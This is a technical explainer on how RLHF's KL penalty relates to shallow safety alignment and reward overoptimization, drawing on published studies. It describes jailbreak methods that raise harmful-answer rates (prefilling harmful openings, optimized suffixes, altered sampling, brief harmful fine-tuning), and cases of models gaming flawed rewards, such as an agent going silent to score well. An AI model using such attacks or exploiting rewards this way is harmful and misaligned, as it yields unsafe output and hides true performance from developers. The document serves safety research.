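# KL penalties, deep safety and reward overoptimization: how the trade-off works

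## The KL penalty, shallow safety and the argument for a trade-off

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which continues documents fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on sample conversations. The next stage uses judgements of answers, and its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

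That score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Past some point, increasing the proxy reward gives them less of what they want, which researchers call reward overoptimization. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes overoptimized models that produce mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in badly wrong answers, repeat text, or suddenly switch languages. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use one as of 2026.

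Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often goes through the same stages under the same KL penalty. A well-documented weakness of this training is that it changes how a model begins an answer far more than how it continues. If the KL penalty causes this weakness, loosening the penalty seems like the remedy, but that would also weaken the safeguard against overoptimization. The seriousness of this dilemma depends on what exactly the penalty measures.

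### The objective and its solution

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log P − log Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a prompt x, a response y, a proxy reward r and a reference model π_ref, RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

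$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the price of moving, in units of reward per nat.

The KL divergence is averaged over the trained model's own responses, so it is much larger when the model adopts new behaviour than when it narrows its existing range, which adds fairly little. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model would give once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats. If it drops half of the reference model's answers (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

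Because a model writes token by token, the probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The divergence for a whole response therefore splits exactly into one term per position:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

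Here y with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens before position t. Training code usually estimates the sum from samples. The model writes a response, both models assign each token a log-probability, and the code adds up the differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token.

The usual KL penalty is averaged over the trained model's own responses, so each position counts only as often as the model reaches it. Suppose a model opens its answer to a dangerous request with a harmful phrase once in ten thousand attempts, and training has shifted its next-token distribution after that phrase by 5 nats. The shift adds 0.0005 nats to the penalty. It therefore helps to distinguish own-output KL, the divergence averaged over what the trained model writes, from harmful-prefix KL, the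 divergence after the opening tokens of a harmful response, however rarely the model would produce them. The usual penalty measures own-output KL.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in this form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the proof, we solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

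The best model under the penalty is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose a reference model gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B once, and B scores one point higher. The optimum gives B about 11% of the time at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and 99.96% at β = 0.1, where the KL divergence from the reference model is about 2.3 nats. That divergence is well worth accepting if B's higher score is correct, but if the score comes from an error in the reward model, the small β makes the error nearly universal. Variety comes from the reference model, because two responses with equal reward keep the odds they had under it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a very large β leaves the reference model almost untouched, and as β approaches zero the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model could produce.

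Dropping the reward model does not remove the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. They turned the solution above around, so that the reward of a response becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and fitted the language model directly to the human preferences. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

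$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the same β as before. With a large β, a small departure from the reference model is enough to account for a given strength of preference; with a small β the model has to move further.

The reference model is seldom the base model. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), it is almost always the initial supervised fine-tuned model, and Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The KL penalty therefore doesn't count changes made during supervised fine-tuning, including any refusals learned from its sample conversations. Most measurements of how deep safety goes do include those changes, because they compare the finished model with the base model.

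### What developers expect of the penalty

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method, gives two reasons for the KL term. The term rewards exploration, which deters the model from collapsing to a single kind of output (mode collapse), and it keeps the model from writing text too unlike the reward model's training data. Rafailov and colleagues give the same two reasons. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows how one term has several effects by folding the penalty into the reward. The reward then includes a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model, which favours fluency, and another for text that is unlikely under the trained model, which favours variety.

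Another purpose of the KL penalty is to preserve what the model already knows. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists this purpose alongside preventing reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy reward. Lambert cites some indirect support from an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. Across several kinds of fine-tuning, the loss of earlier skills closely followed the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. This result links forgetting to drift, but it does not by itself show that a penalty is the best way to limit drift.

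Some developers omit the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model of the same name, found that the penalty mainly hindered training, since the developers expected the model to end up far from where it started. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to other large training runs without it, including one with rule-based rewards, and calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the flaw. The case for the penalty is strongest when the reward comes from a fallible learned model, as rewards for safe behaviour often do.

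### Shallow and deep safety

The terms "shallow" and "deep" safety come from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), published at ICLR 2025. Safety is shallow when training has changed the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. It is deep when the model can return to a safe answer after a response has started harmfully.

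"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested the base and aligned chat versions of two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each with about seven billion parameters. The test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The aligned models usually began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

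Next they forced the base models, which had received no safety training, to begin their answers with such phrases. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
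| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

The aligned versions, with no opening supplied, gave harmful answers in 0% and 2.1% of cases. Starting the base models' answers with a five-word apology closed almost the whole gap. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a pattern the base models learned in pretraining, where text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making the refusal opening likely and leaving everything after it unchanged.

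To test whether existing models had taken the shortcut, they generated a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. At each position in an answer, they gave the aligned model and the base model the same preceding tokens and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so most of what they call the "KL budget" for safety is used on the first few tokens. In the terms used above, this is harmful-prefix KL measured against the base model.

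Qi and colleagues found matching behaviour when they used a prefilling attack, supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the aligned model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers was close to zero without an attack, but rose to 42.1% after five supplied tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. The rate after five tokens was already nearly three quarters of the rate after forty.

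As an extreme case, suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer zero probability but is certain to complete the answer once that token is there. The harmful answer as a whole then has zero probability, so the model will pass any safety test that only involves asking the question. But if someone supplies that first token, the model will give the harmful answer.

Attackers don't need direct control over the opening of the response. They succeeded against the same chat model on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI requests by ending each request with a string optimized to make a compliant opening likely, and on 54.9% by varying the sampling settings. Fine-tuning the model for six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first tokens of the response.

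Other groups have found the same pattern. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the largest differences between base and aligned models were in roughly the first ten tokens, and that a simple linear layer on top of the base model could reproduce most of them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also reports minimal change from the base model at later positions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

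However, the KL curve is an imperfect measure of safety depth because it shows how much a distribution has changed but not in which direction. Young (2026) points out in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that all positions share the same weights, so training aimed at the opening tokens can also shift later tokens in ways unrelated to harm. Young proposes also measuring the probability of recovery after a harmful prefix, as the prefilling test does.

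### The argument for a trade-off

Put together, the two bodies of work suggest an argument in three steps:

1. The KL penalty restrains reward overoptimization, mode collapse and capability loss.
2. The KL penalty keeps safety shallow.
3. So deeper safety requires a looser penalty, and its price is weaker protection against those failures.

The argument for the middle step treats KL divergence as a budget. The base version of Llama-2-7B already answers about 31% of the harmful requests harmlessly. If that chance were the same for every request, a model could become perfectly safe by never giving the other 69% of its answers, which would require a KL divergence of ln(1/0.314), or about 1.16 nats, from the base model. When the opening words determine whether an answer is harmful, all of that divergence falls on the opening. Changing the later tokens too would increase the divergence without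 increasing the reward, so a KL penalty discourages it.

This explanation is plausible, but Qi and colleagues give a different one. They attribute shallow safety to training that takes no account of how far into a reply safe behaviour extends. People who write sample answers do not write refusals that start halfway through a harmful reply. In RLHF, the model's own samples almost never begin harmfully, so the reward rarely penalizes harmful continuations. Young also traces shallowness to the training signal for harm, although his objective includes a KL penalty. If they are right, a smaller β would leave safety about as shallow as before. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues use anchoring to protect safety, keeping the model's predictions for the first few tokens close to the aligned model's during later fine-tuning.

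Young supports this conclusion more explicitly, writing that deeper alignment requires more total KL divergence from the base model and inferring that the model may lose some fluency or knowledge as a result. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports measurements consistent with this view. Supervised training on augmented safety data moved models much further from the base model than DPO did, and more evenly across positions. The paper concludes that stronger robustness requires the larger deviation, but it compares whole training methods with different losses, so it cannot isolate the effect of β.

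The argument for a trade-off requires depth and protection to draw on the same KL budget, but a model may be able to move far in some contexts and hardly at all in others. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a safety-training method for reasoning models, reports high and sustained per-token KL from the base model on safety data and very low KL on general data. In addition, Qi and colleagues measure depth by harmful-prefix KL from the base model, whereas the penalty limits own-output KL from a reference model that has usually already moved away from the base model.

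## What a limit on KL divergence can guarantee when the reward is flawed

The argument for a trade-off starts from the claim that a KL penalty restrains reward overoptimization. Several mathematical results show how much a given limit on KL divergence restrains it. A very small divergence keeps every behaviour close to its original frequency, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows. The guarantee also covers only how often the model does something, and a flawed reward can give an enormous score to something the model rarely does.

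### How far a behaviour can move

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a KL divergence into a limit on behaviour. Take any yes-or-no property A of a response, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request. If the trained model's responses have a KL divergence of κ nats from the reference model's, then

$$\left|\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(A) - \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A)\right| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

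Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, point out that the limit also holds for averages over many prompts. If the average divergence is κ, the average rate can change by at most √(κ/2).

At κ = 0.02 the limit is 10 percentage points. If the reference model helps with 5% of dangerous requests, the trained model can help with at most 15%. At κ = 2 the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The inequality limits how much the model can get better as much as how much it can get worse. If the reference model helps with 40% of dangerous requests, a model within 0.02 nats of it still helps with at least 30%.

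Pinsker's inequality is easy to use but often loose. The smallest KL divergence that can move a behaviour's probability from q to p is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a behaviour that starts at 1%, this formula allows a rise to about 3.6% at κ = 0.02 and to about 58% at κ = 2. At κ = 2 nats, a behaviour that starts at 13.5% or more can rise to 100%. The penalty therefore protects best against behaviour that the reference model rarely shows.

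The κ in these formulas is the divergence for a whole response, but training code often logs it per token. In one of Latif and colleagues' safety-training runs, the logged estimate stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Applying Pinsker's inequality directly to that number would give a limit of 3 percentage points. But the responses averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the total could have been as high as 1.5 nats, which gives a limit of about 86 points.

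A small average KL divergence can also hide a large change on a few prompts. An average of 0.02 nats might consist of 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. If those prompts are the dangerous requests, the model's behaviour on them could change almost completely while its overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most one percentage point.

The same reasoning limits the damage from a flawed reward if the reward's error is bounded. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers a proxy reward whose error always lies within a range of width M. Moving κ nats from the reference model can increase the average error by at most M√(κ/2), which is one point for a range of 10 points and κ = 0.02. Wahi adds that distance alone does not determine how badly a model will exploit the reward, because a small move can concentrate probability on an exploit that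 the reference model already produces fairly often, while a larger move may go in a direction where the reward is accurate.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where the error has no such range. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X, and classify errors by how quickly large values become rare. An error is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls at least exponentially fast as the value grows, as with a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are an example, since extreme gains and losses are far more common than a bell curve predicts.

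Their argument depends on how little KL divergence it takes to make a very rare response less rare. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 100 points above everything else. If the trained model gives this response 1% of the time, the formula above puts the KL divergence at about 0.15 nats. Mean proxy reward rises by one point, although 99 answers in 100 are no better or worse than before. If the reward model overscored the response by 10,000 points, the trained model would need to give it only 0.01% of the time for the same gain, and the KL divergence would drop to about 0.001 nats.

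Larger errors are normally rarer, which pushes the KL divergence needed to exploit them back up. The shape of the reward distribution's tail determines which effect is larger. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding a reward t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ. In each row the trained model raises the probability of exceeding t to 1/t, which adds one point or slightly more to the mean reward.

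| Reward threshold t | Share of responses above t after training | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Under the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by one point falls towards zero as the model shifts probability towards rarer, larger rewards. Under the light tail, it rises towards one nat, and no strategy can achieve that gain with less than about 0.31 nats.

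Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, for any heavy-tailed reward, any target for the mean reward and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit. If the true utility is light-tailed, however, any gain in true utility over the reference model vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero. Proxy reward can therefore grow without bound with no gain in true utility, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

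Raising the penalty coefficient β does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed rewards. The penalized objective has the exact solution π_ref exp(r/β)/Z only if the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses is finite. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at every β, so the objective has no finite optimum.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, Kwa and colleagues show that true utility increases without limit as β approaches zero. Suppose that true utility V and error X follow independent normal distributions under the reference model, with variances of 1 and 4. The optimal policy then gains an average of 1/β in true utility and 4/β in error. Only a fifth of the proxy gain is in true utility, but lowering β from 1 to 0.1 still raises the true gain from 1 to 10, while the KL divergence grows from 2.5 to 250 nats. Under these assumptions,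 overoptimization never happens, and the penalty only limits the gain in true utility.

The existence of a catastrophic model doesn't mean that training will find it. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence will both grow, so true utility can grow as well. They are more worried about the common practice of capping the KL divergence or adjusting β to hold it at a target. Consider a model that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme its hacks are. Under a fixed KL limit, it can get more reward by making its hacks more extreme, as long as it reduces divergence elsewhere. Once the proxy reward is large, hacking less often would lose much of that reward, so the model instead reduces divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers decline.

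KL divergence is vulnerable because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two models. A response that has become ten million times more likely adds little to this average if the model still gives it only 1% of the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case and gives more weight to large ratios. In the one-in-a-billion example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats, against 0.15 for KL. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

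Two models can have similar KL divergences from the reference model and very different exposure to a rare, badly mistaken reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for n = 2. That bound is higher than the 0.15 nats in the example, yet best-of-2 can make a one-in-a-billion response at most twice as likely.

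### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards on random text and Starling's rewards on Llama's text both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's rewards on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues consider the Llama text the more relevant test, because a chat model is a more realistic reference model than a random token generator.

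Random sampling seldom reaches extreme rewards, so they also searched directly for high-reward sequences, using an optimization method normally used to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored about 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, or one in 10⁵⁸². Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily deter this exploit. A response with a far larger reward error and a probability nearer one in a billion would be dangerous, and a limited search cannot rule that out.

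Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for one experiment. In another, they obtained heavy-tailed rewards by searching for tokens that exploited the reward model's own weaknesses. These results support light tails on ordinary text, but they give less assurance that a strong optimizer would not find heavy-tailed rewards.

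Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because the theorem for light-tailed error also assumes that the error is independent of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues think that assumption fails in practice, since experiments with small reward models find overoptimization. In their counterexample, the true utility V follows a bell curve, and the error is zero except when V is between −1 and 1, where the error follows a wider bell curve centred on zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so strong optimization brings the average true utility back to zero.

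The exact solution shows why the penalty cannot prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. β (λ in the paper) divides both parts, so lowering it strengthens both and raising it weakens both. In the paper's two-answer example, RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive during training.

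Stronger guarantees exist for narrower cases. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves limits on how much a KL-regularized learner loses when its model of the reward is somewhat wrong everywhere. The proofs assume light-tailed noise, and the paper leaves the case of heavy-tailed errors open. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

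### A limit measured in one context

Even a small KL divergence protects only the contexts in which developers measure it. Latif and colleagues explain one reason with a standard approximation for a small change u in the model's weights:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} F u$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the reference model's outputs are to each direction of change in the weights, averaged over the training prompts. The weights can move a long way in a direction that barely affects those outputs with almost no increase in the KL divergence measured on those prompts. For example, if no training prompt is in Welsh, a change that affects only Welsh answers doesn't increase the measured KL divergence at all.

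Their experiments had a second mismatch, between the prompts used in training and in testing. They tried to restore safe behaviour in VibeThinker-3B, an open reasoning model with three billion parameters. During training they added a system prompt that told the model to assess each request and refuse harmful ones, because a model that never refuses produces no safe answers to reward. They tested it without that prompt, since people who download an open model may not use one. The KL penalty applied only to responses written with the safety prompt, so limiting that divergence gives no mathematical guarantee about ordinary chat, where the prompt is absent.

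The run with a KL penalty used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The rate of unsafe responses in ordinary chat barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, so the run provides no example of a hidden loss of safety. The number of correct answers on a 200-problem mathematics test fell from 186 to 176, although the penalty had kept the logged divergence low on the safety prompts. The drop came partly from unfinished answers, and with one training run and a p-value of 0.052, it could be due to chance.

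Latif and colleagues also compared two runs of a different training method, evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and keeps the directions that score well. The unsafe rate was 9.9% in the run with a pull back towards the original weights and 13.8% in the run without it. The pull penalizes weight changes equally in every direction, including those that a KL penalty on the training prompts would miss. The result is some evidence against the idea that anchoring always works against safety training, though it comes from one training run per method on one model.

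The same problem arises when own-output KL is small but harmful-prefix KL is large. In the earlier example, a shift after a rare harmful opening added only 0.0005 nats to own-output KL. If nothing else has changed, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any behaviour to 1.6 percentage points across the model's own responses. But if an attacker supplies the opening directly, the divergence is the full 5 nats, and the limit rises above 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out.

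### Natural sentences and unwanted plans

A KL penalty may also constrain a model's writing style more than its goals. One informal view is that the penalty works mainly sentence by sentence, so it discourages gibberish and keeps the text natural, but the model can still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead to a blatant reward hack.

Suppose the reference model would take a hacking approach to a task once in a thousand attempts, and would then carry it out in ordinary prose. If the trained model always takes that approach and then continues much as the reference model would, its KL divergence from the reference model is about 6.9 nats (ln 1000). This holds whether the response has a hundred tokens or ten thousand, because nearly all of the divergence comes from the choice of approach. If the trained model instead always produced the same hundred tokens of gibberish, each with a 1% chance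 under the reference model, the divergence would be about 460 nats.

The KL penalty still discourages plans that the reference model would almost never try. Reinforcement learning may also be unlikely to reach a bizarre solution, since it mostly builds on strategies that have already worked. But the penalty compares probabilities of words or actions, while designers care about outcomes, and a few unusual tokens at the right moment can completely change the outcome.

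Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, doubt that the reference model can reliably identify which plans are out of bounds. They treat it as an imitator of people the designers trust. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator cannot rule out behaviour that those people would never choose, so it gives that behaviour some probability, which reinforcement learning can amplify. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A trained model that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

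Cohen and colleagues prove a result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to simple ones. Whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy can achieve nearly the maximum reward with a limited total KL divergence from the imitator. That divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the reward and the new event, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data. No real system can run this imitator, so they looked for the same effect in an actual language model.

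They trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open base model, to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral itself wrote the student's lines. A separate classifier scored each student reply for positive sentiment, and that score was the reward. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its KL budget early to establish the silence, after which continuing it added little divergence. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time.

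In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unmodified base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. If making a behaviour certain takes 10 nats of KL divergence, the behaviour must have had a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Their experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out. It does not test the further claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is usually simple, because silence was simple for other reasons.

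Lengthening the conversation under the same total KL limit lowered the divergence per token, but the agent stayed silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure KL divergence over a whole episode. They still prefer it to total variation distance, which is based on differences between probabilities, because a finite KL divergence ensures that outcomes impossible under the base model stay impossible. They had first tried the usual per-token penalty with a fixed coefficient, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning.

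## How the KL penalty has performed: reward hacking, diversity and capability

The theorems describe the worst that training on a flawed reward could do under a KL limit. To see what usually happens, researchers have trained models at several values of β and measured reward hacking, variety and capability. Their results on reward hacking conflict, and in the best-known experiment the penalty acted mainly like early stopping. The evidence that the penalty preserves variety and capability is more consistent, although much of it comes from small models or unusual tasks.

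### A reward that rises and then falls

Measuring reward hacking takes two scores, one for the proxy that training maximizes and one for something closer to what the designers want. Human ratings could supply the second score, but collecting them throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

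The proxy reward kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

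The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, best-of-n sampling gains the most gold reward at d = 2 (4 nats) and has lost the whole gain by d = 4 (16 nats). Under the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward declines more slowly after its peak, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

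Gold reward fell, so these reward models do not fit the favourable case described earlier, in which the errors follow a bell curve, are independent of the true reward and never cause overoptimization.

Larger reward models and those trained on more data led to higher gold reward, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both.

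Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then varied β in a separate experiment. At a given KL divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the runs without one but no more gold reward, so all of the extra proxy reward came from exploiting the proxy. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier in training, an effect Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

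Early stopping does offer protection, since a run that stops near the peak in gold reward keeps a gain that a longer run would lose. But developers have to know roughly where the peak is, and in ordinary training they have no gold reward to measure it with. The experiment also gives no support to the stronger idea that a KL penalty steers the model towards better answers at the same distance from the reference model.

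DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-probability ratios, and tried seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset.

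Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Models trained with a loose limit peaked after the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

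Rafailov and colleagues found a drawback to tight KL limits. For models of every size, the length of a response alone was a stronger predictor of the change in its log-probability when the limit was tighter. Length was also a stronger predictor for smaller models. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on the simplest features of the preference data, such as a liking for longer answers. This resembles the budget argument for shallow safety, in which a tight limit favours whichever change gains the most reward per nat of KL.

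### How much divergence the preference data can support

If a KL penalty mostly decides where training stops, developers need a way to choose the stopping point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data behind the reward. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of the possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any one prompt makes a share p of those responses relevant. A developer who has M comparisons and allows K nats of divergence can then gain at most

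$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality, which says the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2K). The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so a model can do no better than pick the best of the responses it has information about. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

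The best KL limit is therefore about ln(pM). A tighter limit stops the model from using everything the data could teach it. Loosening the limit beyond that point gives the model more room to exploit errors without any more information about how to improve. Because the relationship is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons raise the best limit by only about 2.3 nats. The formula gives an upper bound on the gain, so it explains why the gain stops growing but does not describe the fall that follows.

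To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used its labels to train reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

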